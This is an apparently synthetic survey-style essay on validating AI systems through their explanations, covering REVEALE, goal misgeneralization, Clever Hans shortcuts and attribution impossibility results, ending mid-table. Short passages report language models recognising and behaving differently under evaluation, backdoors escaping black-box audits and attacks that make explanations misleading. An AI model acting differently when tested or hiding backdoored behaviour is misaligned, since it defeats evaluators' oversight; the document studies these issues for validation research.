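# What explanations can and cannot validate about AI systems, and the new forms they need

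## Validating an AI system by testing its explanations

Validation means checking that a system does what its designers and users need. Engineers can check most conventional software against a written specification. Systems that learn from data seldom have one, because nobody has fully defined what makes a picture a picture of a horse, or what careful driving requires. Developers therefore judge these systems mostly by their behaviour. They run the system on examples kept out of training, compare its outputs with the ones they wanted, and accept it if the score is high enough.

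Explanation-based validation means accepting or rejecting an AI system based on both its behaviour and whether its explanations pass a test. An explanation may be text that the system generates about its own decision, or something that a separate tool extracts from the system, such as a map of the pixels that mattered to the decision. The critic is the person or program that judges whether an explanation is acceptable.

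*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) sets out this idea as a general framework. The system acts and produces an explanation, and the critic signals whether each is acceptable. If either is not, the procedure collects feedback, for instance by showing the critic an alternative explanation and asking which of the two is closer to the right reasoning. A learning algorithm uses this feedback to correct the system, and the critic tests it again. Ordinary machine learning also uses feedback, but typically only on behaviour.

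### Right answers for the wrong reason

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform video game, shows why the extra test is useful. A neural network controls a character that must dodge obstacles and reach a coin. The network is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A reward function assigns a value to each situation and so defines what training pushes the agent to pursue. Here it gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did in one run.

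In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which always led to the coin on the training levels, so testing them on more levels of that kind could not have distinguished this policy from one of getting the coin.

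More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before deciding to vary it.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Developers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that both sets then often contain the same accidental regularities, so a model that relies on them still scores well. One model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek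 (2025) rank behavioural tests by how far they depart from the training data: the same data, similar data, data from another period or region, and finally a deliberate search for failures, with or without access to the model's internals. The CoinRun agent passes on similar data and fails at the next level. Biecek and Samek add that developers rarely examine models at the higher levels.

Language models are also harder to test because they can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its study distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment at some layers. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

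Researchers have not settled how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work on both sides. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then made it behave as it did with real users by adjusting its activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes at each layer and position while processing an input. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. A good test score from a model that recognises tests may well be sound, but evaluators cannot tell from the score alone.

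### A worked example of the critic's test

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate their framework with a self-driving car. In the training data, the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs, but no dog ever appears alone. Four reward functions fit these data equally well: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, including plastic bags. The designers want the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but a learning algorithm might just as easily learn to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, in which case the car may not stop for a dog on its own.

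The critic asks for an explanation of the reward in a situation the data do cover, a dog accompanied by a human. The explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input influenced one output. It gives 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to objects in general. Dogs alone evidently have little influence on the reward, so the critic rejects the explanation. The procedure then presents an explanation from another candidate reward function, "pedestrians or dogs", and the critic ranks it higher.

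So a question about a familiar situation exposes a fault that would otherwise appear only in an unfamiliar one, and nobody has to put a loose dog in front of a car. The critic can ask it without a list of the situations missing from the data, but needs to know what makes a situation good or bad. That is not a small requirement, because someone who has never considered loose dogs could read the 0.15 and approve it.

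The evidence so far comes from five small simulated domains and from REVEALE, an earlier method by the same authors that serves as the framework's case study.

### Kinds of explanation in use

Explanations in this framework can take different forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, sorts explanations into feature attributions, concepts, examples, simpler stand-in models and natural language. It also separates local explanations, which concern single cases, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Work on robots and planning adds model reconciliation, which explains a decision by correcting a mismatch between a person's model of the system and the system's own model. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (2023) applies this method to reward functions.

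Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, complain that researchers have largely forgotten explanations of how training produced a system's behavior. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a map of the pixels that led to the mistake explains that one error, but an explanation of how training produced it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

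| Type of explanation | Question it answers | Behaviour it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | Which parts of this input influenced this output, and how strongly? | One output; averages over many outputs give a rough overall ranking |
| Counterfactuals and examples | What change to the input would change the output? Which cases does the system treat alike? | One decision and its neighbours, or a set of typical cases |
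| Policy summaries | What does the agent do in the situations that matter most? | A policy, through selected situations |
| Model reconciliation | Where does a person's model of the system differ from the system's own? | Decisions that turn on the difference |
| Stated reasons, including chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer) | What reason does the model give? | One answer or one run |
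| Readouts of activations | What information is present at this layer and position? | One moment of processing |
| Traces of internal computation | Which internal steps led from this input to this output? | One output |
| Training-data attribution | Which training examples made the model respond this way? | One output or a learned tendency |
| Formal explanations | What can one prove or estimate about outputs on all inputs of some kind? | A defined set of inputs |

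### Scope

Most rows of the table cover one output or one run, but the claims people want to validate, such as "this car stops for dogs", cover far more. An explanation's scope is the range of behaviour about which a critic can use it to accept or reject claims. We can determine the scope by asking what the explanation explains, what vocabulary it uses, and what claim a critic could use it to reject.

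The thing explained may be one output, a run, a policy, a set of inputs or a group of agents. Droste, Deters and colleagues, in *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, work from a definition on which a system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it, for some addressee, in some context. Calling a system "explainable" without those details therefore tells a critic very little. (Sheh and Monteath use the word "scope" more narrowly, for the difference between justifying particular decisions and teaching someone how the system decides in general.)

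An explanation can convey only what its vocabulary can express. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, objects that single-number attributions show how much a feature matters, but not for whom, under what conditions, or in combination with what.

SHAP, a common attribution method, adds features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the output, averaged over every possible order. Suppose the car's only features are "pedestrian" and "dog", both are present, and the comparison is an empty road. Under the rule "stop only for a pedestrian with a dog", the feature added last changes the output. Under "stop for a pedestrian or a dog", the feature added first does. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so both rules give each feature half the credit. The critic would see identical explanations for the dangerous rule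 and the safe one. The fault is visible in the framework's example because the list of features has a separate entry for the combination.

One explanation can refute a general statement much more easily than it can support one. For example, one image in which a classifier relied on the background is enough to reject the claim that it always looks at the animal, but one image in which it relied on the animal does not establish that claim.

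Explanations that summarise a whole model cover more of its behaviour, but any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Li proves how a change in the inputs can expose the difference. Suppose the explanation is used as a stand-in for the model, and its average error on ordinary inputs is within ε of the model's. Suppose also that in some region of inputs its average error is at least δ higher than the model's. If a share λ of the inputs now comes from that region and the rest are still ordinary inputs, the stand-in's average error exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a gap of at most 0.01 grows to at least 0.04. The theorem assumes that such a region exists and gives no method for finding it.

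### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and notes that an explanation can have either without the other. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, likewise argues that one can assess an explanation's accuracy independently of the understanding it produces.

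An explanation can also be faithful but have too small a scope for the claim being tested. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped the heatmaps of a horse classifier and found four strategies behind the same label. In one group the classifier detected a horse and rider, in another it detected wooden hurdles and similar surroundings, and in the other two it detected a source tag in the corner of the photograph. A heatmap from the horse-and-rider group can be entirely faithful without showing that the classifier uses the tags elsewhere, so its scope is too small to support the claim that the classifier recognises horses.

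As an example of the opposite failure, suppose one program predicts reoffending and a second has learned to write explanations by imitating human ones. The second program writes, "The score always depends on the defendant's record." This statement has wide scope, because it covers every case and a critic could test it, but nothing in how it was produced ties it to the computation behind the score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses the example of a judge reading such predictions to argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

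Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Researchers also sometimes define faithfulness differently. For Li, a faithful explanation reflects the true relationships in the data. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained five equally accurate types of model on them. SHAP's score for credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models, against a true value of 31.25. Li treats this spread as a weakness of single explanations. It is less of a problem if the aim is to validate a particular model, because the five models may really use credit history differently, and each score may describe its own model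 correctly.

### The framework's unfinished work

Mahmud and colleagues name three next steps: explanations in natural language, more informative tests, and formal guarantees that allow for different assumptions about the critic's accuracy.

Natural-language explanations are easier for non-specialists to understand than a list of weights, and they can express the conditions that single numbers leave out. It is also easiest to make them sound plausible when they are wrong.

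More informative tests would let a critic find a fault with fewer questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers some early evidence on using explanations to direct human teaching. Twelve participants gave demonstrations under three conditions, and the learned reward improved on average only when an explanation guided them. The gain was small, 0.021 on a normalised scale, and much of it seems to have come from the weighting that explanations made possible in the learning step. When only weighted rewards were compared, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Five participants preferred the explanations, and five preferred watching the robot's behaviour.

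The guarantees may be the most pressing of the three. In the framework's basic version, the learning algorithm assigns zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with the critic's feedback, so one mistaken verdict can rule out the correct one. Critics do make mistakes, and programs acting as critics make some characteristic ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the reasoning of language models that judge other models' answers. Sometimes the judge really checks the answer, sometimes it defers to claims in the transcript, and sometimes it reasons plausibly to the wrong verdict. For one weak pairing of models, human or automated reviewers flagged 30–75% of the correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them.

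A critic can also check an explanation's prose without checking the attributions behind it. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), one language model turns attributions into prose and another, the critic, accepts or rejects the prose for faithfulness to the attributions, coherence, completeness and freedom from invented causes. If the attributions misdescribe the underlying model, an accurate paraphrase of them still passes.

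### Validation instead of explanation

Some legal scholars argue that regulation should rely more on validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable and consistent, than on explainability. Explanation methods are often unreliable, and a poor explanation can make people think they understand a system when they don't, or lead them to trust a wrong recommendation. Outcome tests work on both opaque and transparent systems, and a diagnostic tool that passes them can be useful even if nobody can explain it. These scholars still think developers should invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

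*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets an auditor choose inputs and see outputs but nothing inside the system. According to the paper, AI systems are well suited to this kind of audit because an auditor can test them on situations that have not yet arisen.

Explanations can be misleading. Biecek and Samek describe an attack that made a supposedly interpretable classifier "explain" a picture of a bird by reference to cars. But outcome tests can also miss problems, as they did with the horse classifier. It had excellent test accuracy on a standard collection of 9,963 images, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the source tag. Nobody had noticed the tags until Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that the heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner of the image. Cutting the tag out of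 horse pictures significantly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label the car a horse. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used related techniques to show that such shortcuts are also widespread in models that learn without labels.

A defender of outcome testing could answer that the decisive evidence was still behavioural, as it was for Clever Hans, the horse in early twentieth-century Berlin after whom researchers named the effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, but failed when Pfungst arranged for questioners who did not know the answer. This is a good point, because behaviour can settle the matter once somebody has the right test in mind. But the heatmap suggested which edits to test, out of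 an unmanageable number of possible edits to thousands of pictures, and those edits in turn checked whether the heatmap was faithful.

How much access regulators should demand is still disputed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that queries alone are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger switches on unwanted behaviour. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's outputs on those cases without fixing the flawed reasoning. Casper and colleagues add that explanations built from black-box access are often unreliable, so an auditor who wants to test a system's reasons will usually need to see inside it.

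## Testing a learned reward function through feature attributions

REVEALE is the most fully developed use of the framework, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein designed it in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) for agents that have to infer a reward function from examples of behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers choose the intended reward function themselves in each experiment, so they can measure how much the explanations help.

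### Inferring a reward from ranked trajectories

The agent starts with pairs of trajectories and a record of which one in each pair was better. Neither has to be good. A candidate reward function R gives a number to each state, meaning the situation at one moment, and a trajectory's reward is the sum over its states. REVEALE scores each candidate by how well it predicts the rankings, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

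P(τ₁ ranks above τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories, and β expresses how reliable the rankings are. At β = 0, either trajectory is equally likely to rank higher. Suppose a candidate gives 0 to a trajectory in which the car stops and −1 to one in which it drives on. Under this candidate, stopping ranks higher with probability 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.99 if β = 5. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed rankings over all the pairs gives the likelihood of the dataset. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a prior to give each candidate a probability, and the agent adopts the most probable one.

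This procedure gets stuck on the self-driving car's four candidate rules. The table shows each rule as a weighted sum of four features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The sum is the reward for driving on, so the car should stop when it is negative. The numbers are a simplified illustration, not taken from the paper.

| Stop for | Pedestrian | Dog | Both together | Any object | Total for pedestrian with dogs | Total for dog alone |
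|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Pedestrians with dogs | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Any object | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All four rules give −1 for driving on in front of a pedestrian with dogs, so any ranking of that kind is equally probable under each rule, and even a thousand more would not help tell the rules apart. Experiments by Mahmud and colleagues also show that more data eventually stops helping. They varied the size of the dataset from 2 to 2,048, and accuracy in new situations stopped improving beyond 128 for linear reward functions (weighted sums like those in the table) and beyond 1,024 for neural networks.

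### The query and the update

To test the agent, the critic (Mahmud and colleagues say "tester") picks a state from the training data and asks the agent to explain the reward there. The agent returns the reward and a feature attribution, which REVEALE can compute in several ways. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the reward would change if each feature increased slightly. A saliency map, as Mahmud and colleagues define it, gives the same rates without their plus or minus signs. LIME samples many states near the chosen one, fits a linear formula to their rewards, and gives the coefficients. For a linear reward function, LIME and the gradient give the same attribution.

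If the critic approves the explanation, the algorithm stores it as the correct explanation for that state. If not, the critic can write out the correct attribution. Mahmud and colleagues call this an oracle explanation and expect it to be hard to collect outside simple domains. If the critic doesn't provide one, the agent draws another explanation from its current distribution, and the critic ranks the two.

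The algorithm turns each answer into a constraint. When an explanation is approved or supplied by an oracle, a reward function must produce exactly that explanation in that state. When two explanations are ranked, the reward function's explanation must be closer to the preferred one than to the other. The algorithm rules out every reward function that breaks a constraint, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and adopts the most probable one. It repeats the tests until a reward function passes them all.

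Suppose the agent begins with "pedestrians with dogs". Its gradient explanation is the row of weights (0, 0, −1, 0). The critic sees that dogs have no weight of their own, rejects this explanation, and prefers the one from "pedestrians or dogs", (−1, −1, +1, 0). For linear rewards, REVEALE measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. The ranking eliminates "pedestrians with dogs". It also eliminates "any object", whose explanation is equally far from both, because the rule keeps only reward functions whose explanations are strictly closer to the preferred one. "Pedestrians" remains, because its explanation has a similarity of 0.58 to the preferred one and 0 to the rejected one. A car with this reward function would still ignore a lone dog, so the critic has to reject a second explanation in the next round.

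Approving an explanation constrains the reward function much more than ranking explanations does. The gradient of a linear reward function is the same in every state, so one approved explanation fixes all the weights, up to a common scale. A critic who approves one bad explanation has in effect chosen the final reward function, and the agent will give the same bad explanation for any state the critic asks about later.

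For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues replace the strict constraints with penalties. Training minimises a loss for misfit with the ranked trajectories plus a loss for misfit with the critic's feedback, weighted by λ. Mistaken feedback then biases training away from the correct reward function but doesn't rule it out.

### What one explanation can settle

Mahmud and colleagues prove several results for linear reward functions, which have the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The gradient of this function is w in every state, so a single correct gradient explanation from the critic fully identifies the intended reward function.

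This is true almost by definition, since a critic who can write out the correct gradient has written down the reward function. But it also shows why a question about a familiar situation can reveal something about an unfamiliar one. In a linear reward function, the weight on dogs when a pedestrian is present also applies when the dog is alone, so an explanation of one state holds for all of them. If the reward function isn't linear, the critic loses this guarantee and can't detect the problem from a gradient at one state.

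Rankings are less informative, but a few of them can go a long way. Each one cuts the space of possible weights in two, and a random cut removes half of it on average. After k rankings, an expected share of 1/2ᵏ remains, so removing x% of the ambiguity takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

rankings. For 99% this is 6.6, or 7 in practice. The proof treats the explanations as random vectors and the rankings as correct, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may not hold in practice. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at 64 ranked explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks. The formula also measures only the volume of what remains, and the last 1% may still include reward functions that ignore lone dogs.

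An oracle saliency map gives the size of each weight but not its sign. With d features, up to 2ᵈ combinations of signs fit the map, or 32 for five features. More maps cannot resolve this ambiguity, because a map at any other state gives the same sizes.

### Results in five small domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated domains in which training left something ambiguous:

- In WaterWorld, water always occupies the same grid squares during training, so the agent may learn to avoid the squares instead of the water.
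- In DogWalk, the car must learn to stop for both pedestrians and dogs.
- In LavaLand, lava never appears in training.
- In AVNav, a car chooses between roads, and the roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records.
- CoinRush resembles CoinRun, but the misleading regularity is the fixed colours of coins and enemies.

The reward functions are neural networks in AVNav and CoinRush and linear in the others. The figures below are average rewards in test environments over 60 runs, each with a different random seed and dataset. The baseline infers a reward from ranked trajectories alone, and the methods in the explanation columns also use the critic's rankings of explanations.

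| Domain | Baseline | Gradient | Saliency | LIME | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations brought the agent to or very near the optimum in four domains and closed about two thirds of the gap in AVNav. LIME did worse there. Mahmud and colleagues think this is because LIME draws on many neighbouring states, so errors from imprecise feedback spread to all of them. When the critic supplied exact explanations instead of rankings, LIME's average in AVNav rose from −5.07 to −4.29.

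Some bad outcomes don't show up in the averages. The worst CoinRush run with ranked gradients scored 17.7. In DogWalk, agents trained with gradients or LIME still entered the risky states about 11% of the time, although their average reward was within 0.01 of the optimum.

*REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, reports separate results with the same pattern in DogWalk. The baseline scored −6.10, saliency scored −13.50, and gradients matched the optimum at −2.60. In that paper's CoinRush results, however, ranked LIME explanations scored 32.00, below the baseline's 33.30, so even an explanation that keeps the sign does not always help.

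### Why saliency did worse than no explanation

Saliency explanations lowered the average reward in DogWalk from −4.19 to −15.6, and the worst run from −6.8 to −23.0. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a sign in saliency explanations, which identified dogs as important but could not show whether a dog should count for or against driving on. This explains why saliency didn't solve the problem, but not why it did much worse than the baseline, which had no information about the sign either.

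The simplified weights suggest why. The intended rule gives −1 to a pedestrian, −1 to a dog and +1 to both together. A reward function with weights of −1, +1 and −1 has an identical saliency map, because the weights are the same size, so the critic approves it. It also fits the training data, since it too gives a total of −1 for driving on in front of a pedestrian with dogs. But it gives +1 for driving on when a dog is alone. The baseline can put almost no weight on dogs, which produces a car that ignores them. Saliency feedback requires a large weight, and if the sign is wrong, the car is rewarded for not stopping.

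In LavaLand, saliency helped, perhaps because the agent's score had little room to fall: the baseline averaged −7.72, close to its worst run of −7.8. In the workshop version, saliency's average of −5.50 is halfway between the optimum of −2.5 and saliency's worst run of −8.5, as one would expect from an agent that guesses the sign of lava's reward correctly half the time. I would not put much weight on this, since every saliency run in the conference version scored about −5.5.

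Keeping the sign solves this problem with no extra work. It is harder to know in advance what other information an explanation has left out.

### Interactions between features

Gradients keep the sign of a feature's effect but can fail to reveal rules that depend on combinations. Let a be 1 when a pedestrian is present and b be 1 when a dog is present, and let the reward for driving on be R = −ab. This reward encodes the dangerous rule "stop only for pedestrians with dogs" without a separate feature for the combination. The gradient for a is −b, and the gradient for b is −a.

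On an empty road, a = b = 0 and both gradients are zero, so the explanation is the same as for a reward function that ignores pedestrians and dogs. When both are present, each gradient is −1. A critic checking whether the car has learned about dogs sees the −1 for dogs and approves, although the car will not stop for a dog on its own. The fault is therefore hidden in the familiar situation that revealed it in the framework's example. To notice anything odd, the critic would have to ask about a pedestrian alone, where the gradient is 0 for the pedestrian and −1 for the dog.

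LIME's scores depend on which neighbours it samples. If it weights all four combinations of pedestrian and dog equally, it assigns −0.5 to each feature under "stop only for both" and also under "stop for either". As with SHAP, the critic can't use these scores to distinguish the two rules.

The DogWalk domain includes "human and dog together" as a feature, which avoids the difficulty. The workshop version does not list this feature. A designer who adds it has already guessed that the combination might matter.

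A different form of explanation, the second derivative, could show the interaction without that guess. It measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature increases. For R = −ab, it is −1 everywhere, even on the empty road. But the critic would have to read 10 pairs for five features and 4,950 for a hundred. Second derivatives can also miss interactions among three or more features. For R = −abc, every first and second derivative is zero when all three features are absent.

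### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Unlike gradients, which describe a model only near a given input, some attribution methods compare that input with others further away. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large group of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if its explanation of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of the models' individual explanations. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a comparison input to the input being explained.

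Even when a reward depends on only one feature, a complete attribution method may not show a critic how changing that feature would affect the reward. Suppose the feature is a car's speed, on a scale where 0 is standing still and 1 is the current speed, and the method uses standing still as its comparison. Under one reward function, the reward rises steadily from 0 to 1. Under another, it rises from 0 to 1.5 at half the current speed, then falls to 1. A complete method must give speed a score of 1 in both cases. But going slightly faster would increase the first reward and reduce the second, so the critic cannot tell from the score whether speeding up would increase the reward.

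The example works because the comparison point is far from the current speed and the reward function can take any shape in between. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore assume a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Linear models don't meet it because their slope is the same everywhere, so the theorem doesn't affect REVEALE's guarantees for linear rewards. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME, which are not complete. In the speed example, the gradients are +1 and −1, and they correctly predict the effect of a small change. But removing the pedestrian from beside a dog is a large change, so the critic faces the same problem as with R = −ab.

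Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether a reward function favours higher speeds, one can evaluate it at a slightly higher speed. They find that repeated evaluation can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Work from 2026 adds another impossibility result and a more modest standard for using attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Dogs that appear only with pedestrians are a clear example. Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. That may suit someone studying the data, but it would be of little use to REVEALE's critic, who has to judge one reward function, because the average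 over the four candidate rules describes none of them.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every method of this kind depends on choices such as the comparison inputs or how it perturbs features, and that anyone who reports scores should also state those choices. For REVEALE, this would mean telling the critic whether the scores keep their sign and which neighbouring states LIME sampled. The critic could then at least see which claims the scores cannot support.

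### Asking about the reward directly

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) test learned rewards with direct questions instead of explanations. They want a short set of questions, like a driver's test, that a person can put to any robot. A robot passes if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. The robot's own reward function need not be identical to the person's, since doubling every reward, for example, would not change what the robot does.

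The test is exact if the robot acts optimally under its own reward function and that function is linear in features it shares with the person. For each state, the tester compares the best action with a worse one and calculates the difference in the features the robot can expect to encounter afterwards, giving less weight to later ones. These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ. If w′ is the robot's list of weights, the robot passes when every entry of Δw′ is positive, meaning it prefers the better action in every comparison. Many of the rows are redundant. In a small grid world with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water, two questions are enough. One tests whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the other whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

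The tester can ask for the weights, the rewards of particular states, estimates of long-term value, or preferences between trajectories. If there are k features, the tester can work out the weights from the rewards of at most k well-chosen states. If the tester can see only the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible.

This comparison shows that REVEALE's explanations are most useful to a tester who doesn't know which situation is missing from the training data. If the tester asks only about states in that data, where dogs always appear with pedestrians, the answers don't provide enough independent equations to separate the two weights. A gradient explanation provides the missing information. But a tester who thinks to ask for the reward of driving on when there is a dog and no pedestrian gets the answer without any explanation.

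Mahmud and colleagues correctly say that value alignment verification can detect a misaligned reward but not repair it. Their claim that it cannot verify performance in novel situations is too strong. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions, dynamics and starting points differ. But the proof makes the strong assumption that the tester can construct any test environment and read off the robot's entire optimal policy in it. The criticism is fairer for the tests that Brown and colleagues actually ran.

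### Missing features, behaviour over time and human critics

If the list of features doesn't include dogs, the critic can check the car's feature attributions for every state in the dataset without learning how the car treats dogs. REVEALE's guarantees for linear rewards assume that some set of weights on the listed features expresses the intended reward. If none does, an accurate critic may reject every candidate, leaving the algorithm with no reward function to return.

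The critic also has to understand the features. *Tell my why*, an anonymous conference submission from 2024, criticises REVEALE on this point because many robots combine camera, laser and other sensor readings that people cannot easily interpret individually.

Even an understandable feature can have a misleading weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts, but which gradients, LIME, SHAP and other popular methods still assign importance to. Suppose a car's camera overcounts pedestrians in bright light, and a second sensor measures only the glare. A good model would subtract the glare reading from the pedestrian reading, so glare would get a substantial weight. A critic who reasons that glare is irrelevant to whether a car should stop would reject a reward function that works.

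REVEALE explains the reward of one state at a time, not the policy that chooses the car's actions. A car whose reward function has exactly the right weights can still brake too late because it underestimates its stopping distance. Attributions over the reward function would not reveal this fault, which lies in how the car predicts or plans.

*Tell my why* uses explanations based on time steps rather than features. A person compares two stretches of behaviour, says which is better, and marks the time steps that mattered to the decision. The training procedure computes a gradient-based explanation of the reward model and sums the absolute values at each step. It then penalises the model where the sums disagree with the person's marks, to make the model's explanation match the person's.

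The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons per run and ten runs in each condition. Average scores during training were higher with the marks in all three environments, but the confidence intervals overlapped in two of them. Only the one-legged Hopper clearly learned faster with the marks, and both methods eventually reached the same reward. The marks show which steps mattered but not why, and a marked step may have been good or bad.

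Neither project tested its method on people. *Tell my why* used a simulated teacher, though it included five patterns of error that human teachers might show. Mahmud and colleagues report no user study and assume that the critic's feedback is accurate. Sixty runs with 64 rankings each would require 3,840 judgements for a single linear domain, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Brown and colleagues ran a small pilot with human preferences in a driving simulation. The resulting test classified robots with 72% accuracy, whereas the best tests built from simulated preferences reached 100%, in one case with only six questions.

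People may also judge similarity differently from the algorithm. The theory behind REVEALE assumes that the critic and the agent share a measure such as cosine similarity. Suppose each explanation lists the weights on pedestrian, dog and both together, and the critic must choose between (−1, 0, 0), which ignores lone dogs, and (0, −1, −1), which gives dogs the right weight but ignores lone pedestrians. A critic who is checking for dogs could reasonably choose the second. But the intended reward function, (−1, −1, +1), has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the first explanation and 0 to the second, so the strict update would eliminate the intended function.

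## Identifying what a game-playing agent is trying to achieve

REVEALE's critic can ask about the reward function itself. Many game-playing agents offer nothing so convenient. A neural network takes in the screen and picks a move, and a critic who wants to know what the agent is after has to infer it from explanations of its moves. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how well people can do this. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, the study of explanations for agents trained by reward.)

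### Four goals in one game

The researchers used Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. They trained four agents, each with its own reward function:

- "Eat dots" gives +1 for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" gives +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- "Survive" gives +0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive.
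- "Lose a life" gives −0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants came from a crowdsourcing site. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

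| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
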